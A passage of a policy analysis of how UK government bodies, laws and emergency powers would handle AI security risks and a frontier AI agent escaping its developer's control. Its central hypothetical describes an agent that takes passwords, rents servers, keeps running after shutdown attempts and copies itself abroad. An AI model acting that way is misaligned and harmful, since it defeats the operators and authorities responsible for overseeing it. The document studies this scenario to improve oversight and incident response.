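The Security Strategy committed the government to understanding the security risks of AI as part of a wider agenda, and ministers later cited AISI's research as the way to do so. The Joint Committee had difficulty finding a minister to question, which suggests that responsibility for the agenda was unclear even inside government.

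| | Weapons and cyber-attack | Accidents and loss of control | Main body | What that body can do about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan | Not separated from other risks | Not separated from other risks | AISI | Research, and tests with developers' consent |
| Defence Review | New pathogens; attacks on networks | No recommendation | Ministry of Defence | Develop defences and direct the armed forces |
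| Security Strategy | Part of the agenda on AI's security risks | Absent from McFadden's statement at the launch | AISI, then in the technology department | Research and advice |

The Ministry of Defence is the only body in the table that commands armed forces, but it has no authority over civilian AI companies.

### How departments divide the work

The *Guide to the UK National Security Community* (2025), written by and for people who work in national security, describes officials' duties. It comes from the College for National Security, the part of the Cabinet Office that trains officials in the subject. The National Security Secretariat, also in the Cabinet Office, runs COBR, the emergency meetings through which ministers manage a crisis. The Secretariat also coordinates the response to major cyber incidents and makes sure the country is prepared for chemical, biological and radiological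 attacks.

If a terrorist used an AI model to help make a pathogen, the UK Health Security Agency would lead on the disease and the environment department would lead the recovery, as it did after the 2018 Novichok poisonings in Salisbury. The health department keeps a national stockpile of medical countermeasures. These duties apply whether or not the attacker used AI, so Britain has a fairly complete system for responding to this kind of misuse, though not necessarily for preventing it.

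The College for National Security's entry for the technology department, which was then responsible for AISI, is less helpful. It lists the department's work on quantum technology, robotics, engineering biology, semiconductors and disinformation, but mentions neither AI nor AISI. The omission may just be careless drafting, but an official who consulted the entry would not learn whom to call about an uncontrolled model.

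One team in the department came close to having responsibility for severe AI risks. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, the department set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to work with AISI on reducing the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. The team's role was to coordinate, and the department ceased to exist in July 2026.

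Burnham's reorganisation at least brought more of the relevant people together. The Cabinet Office now contains both AISI and the National Security Secretariat, and the AI Taskforce reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan told the Commons on 12 October that Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). These changes should speed up decisions from the top, but ministers have not said publicly who would run the hour-to-hour response to a loss of control.

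### The risk register and the resilience plans

The government uses a list of risks to decide who is in charge of most emergencies. Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and assign a lead department to prepare for it. The public version of the list is the National Risk Register.

The College's guide directs officials to the 2023 edition of the register, in which the government classed AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change and antibiotic resistance. Chronic risks do their damage gradually, and the government expects to manage them mainly through long-term policy rather than emergency response. This approach is reasonable for AI's effects on jobs or public debate, but it is poor preparation for an AI agent that could do most of its damage in a couple of days.

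In July 2025 the government published a Resilience Action Plan for emergencies in general and a separate analysis of chronic risks, which again included AI. MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* reports that the rapid growth of AI and new technology is central to the UK's resilience plan for national security. In October 2026 Narayan described work on responding to AI agents that cause serious harm as "first steps", so ministers had made AI a priority for resilience before they had a procedure for this kind of emergency.

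### A model beyond its operators' control

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased AI agent. One Friday evening, its engineers discover that the agent has obtained passwords it should not have, rented computers in a British data centre and kept working after they cut off its access. They decide to tell the British government.

A developer that lost control of an AI agent would probably call the AI Security Institute (AISI), which may know the developer's earlier models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Both calls would be voluntary. If the agent had taken personal data, data protection law might require the company to notify the Information Commissioner within 72 hours. If it had disrupted an electricity supplier, the supplier would have to tell its regulator under the Network and Information Systems Regulations, which cover essential services. But neither law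 requires a developer to report that it has lost control of a model. *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs published on 18 November 2026, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps.

AISI could then help the engineers work out what the agent was trying to do, and the NCSC could help the agent's victims protect their networks. Neither could order the company to do anything. In August the NCSC had sensibly urged organisations to limit what agents can reach, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). In this case the developer can no longer shut the agent down.

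If the harm looked serious enough, the National Security Secretariat could call a COBR meeting. Ministers have not said which of them would chair it. The Cabinet Office is the obvious choice to lead, but it is developing the plans with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and has not published who would do what in a real incident.

Someone then has to switch off the rented computers. The data centre's owner would probably agree if asked, since the agent had used stolen passwords. If the owner refused, ministers could consider emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These can be very broad, and can include taking control of property, but ministers can make them only if there is an emergency, the regulations are urgently needed, and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and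 after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

The main difficulty is the Act's definition of an emergency. It covers threats of serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to supplies of money, food, energy or communications. It also covers threats to national security, but only from war or terrorism. An AI agent that was shutting down power stations would qualify, but one that was only copying itself between servers might not, even though it would be easiest to switch off at that stage.

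Criminal law would not help much either. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes people who knowingly break into computers, but the engineers did not intend the agent to break into any. Police could look for anyone who had deliberately helped the agent.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October 2026, would give ministers a quicker way to act. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says the bill treats larger data centres as essential services and applies to companies that provide relevant services in Britain, even if they are based abroad. As introduced, the bill would also let ministers give directions to regulated organisations on national security grounds. It seems this power could cover an order to a data centre to disconnect certain machines.

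If the agent had also copied itself to Virginia and Singapore, British ministers would have to ask the US and Singaporean governments for help. The developer would still hold the most useful information, such as how the agent had behaved in earlier tests.

This case is also fairly easy, because the developer noticed the problem and reported it. The House of Lords Library distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising a system properly because they trust it too much or cannot follow its decisions. In a passive case, such as a bank gradually handing its lending decisions to AI agents, people might never think there was an incident to report.

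### Proposals for governing loss of control

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* on 3 February 2026. The Centre sees the problem as partly one of organisation. Its AI page, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI*, lists government coordination in response to AI risks and incidents among the Centre's areas of work.

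Its two companion papers address practical weaknesses in the case above. One, published the day before, describes a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" for systematically finding and analysing worrying autonomous behaviour in the real world, so the government would not have to rely entirely on developers to report it. The other, from September 2025, discusses using the promised AI bill to improve emergency preparation.

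The government had also commissioned advice from the research organisation RAND. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. RAND also said that developers should decide in advance how to escalate and contain an incident, and that governments should consider mandatory reporting and should protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

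A reporting duty would be hard to enforce without a definition of what must be reported. Models often do small things that their operators did not want, such as deleting the wrong file. Requiring companies to report every example would overwhelm officials with trivial cases, but if companies had to report only disasters, the reports would come too late. A sensible threshold might be an agent that gains access it was not given, or that keeps running after someone has tried to stop it.

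Narayan announced first steps more than fourteen months after RAND's report. The government was then considering how companies could identify and report near misses, which is close to what RAND had suggested.

### The government's position, and the case for it

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government would publish an AI Security Strategy. Narayan replied on 5 March without saying whether it would. He described a "long‑term, science‑led approach" to emerging risks, including the possibility of very rapid progress, and pointed to the national security agenda and AISI's work. Almost everything he listed was a way of learning about risks or encouraging others to reduce them. He did not say who would act if progress was very rapid.

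There is a good case for managing without a new strategy or regulator. AISI gets early access to models partly because companies see it as a scientific partner, and they may tell it less if it can punish them. Sector regulators know far more about hospitals and power stations than a new AI regulator would. COBR does not need a separate plan for every crisis, and emergency powers exist for events that nobody foresaw. A law passed in 2024 could easily have been out of date by 2026.

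Foreign companies could also respond to new rules by keeping their models out of Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. If that is right, Britain already has most of the EU's problem without a general AI law. Matching the EU would raise the share by four percentage points. That would hurt British defenders, who need the latest models to find software flaws, but not enough to rule out new rules.

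The argument about AISI is convincing when companies want to cooperate but weaker when they do not, as the reported withholding of Anthropic's latest model in September 2026 showed. Narayan said ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the American government to keep AISI's access, including at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. AISI was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The diplomacy seems to have helped, but a testing system that needs this much diplomacy is fragile.

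Sector regulators can tell an electricity company how to use AI safely, but they do not supervise the laboratory where a developer trains the model and first runs it. In the imagined case, the agent escaped before anyone had sold it to a regulated business.

Emergency powers come too late to make a company report a near miss or test a model properly before release. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to fill part of the gap by letting the government shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres in an emergency. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that he called this a "vital safety net". The amendment would deal with the quiet copying that may fall outside the 2004 Act, but only on computers in Britain, and officials would still need to find out which to switch off.

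The existing system works best once AI has caused a familiar kind of emergency, and is weakest in the hours or months before. A reporting duty for companies looks like the most useful single addition. It would cost them little, and the information would help even when the computers involved were abroad.

The government already has more direct authority over its own networks than over AI companies. In two pilot programmes, officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work. Addressing these vulnerabilities makes public services harder for a criminal or an uncontrolled agent to break into, whatever Parliament decides about AI companies.

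### The promised law on frontier models

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July. Clifford had asked for clarity quickly, and ministers appeared to begin providing it in January 2025. When they accepted his recommendation 23, they added that they intended to make AISI a statutory body, with its own legal basis, and would consult on legislation.

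The House of Lords Library describes how the government's plans for a bill then changed. In March 2025 the AI minister, Feryal Clark, said the government was still refining its proposals and would consult "in due course". In June the *Guardian* reported that ministers had dropped plans for a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next parliamentary session. By December Kendall had told MPs she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act, not "a big all-encompassing bill".

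Ministers may have had good reasons for each change of mind, but together the changes left companies without the clarity Clifford wanted. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later, in a Cabinet Office press release, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no general power to stop them.

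On 19 October the government chose to act through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a government amendment meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation would follow.

Smith thought the clause went much further, and that an AI developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based, if an energy company used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, test its models or require it to test them, and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith objected that ministers had introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine them.

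The two descriptions are compatible, because a broad clause can give ministers powers that they plan to use narrowly. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair, particularly because the government had been promising a consultation on frontier AI since January 2025. The clause also seems to apply to developers through their customers, so a company that supplied models to hospitals could be covered, while one testing a dangerous agent internally, as in the case above, might not be.

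A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed gaps including access to models, controls on how companies use them before release, and the power to restrict or halt them. The MPs wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and a government strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. They also thought ministers answerable to Parliament, rather than scientists or companies, should decide which risks society accepts. AISI "is not a regulator", they wrote, and it still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation almost two years after ministers had said they would put it on a statutory footing.
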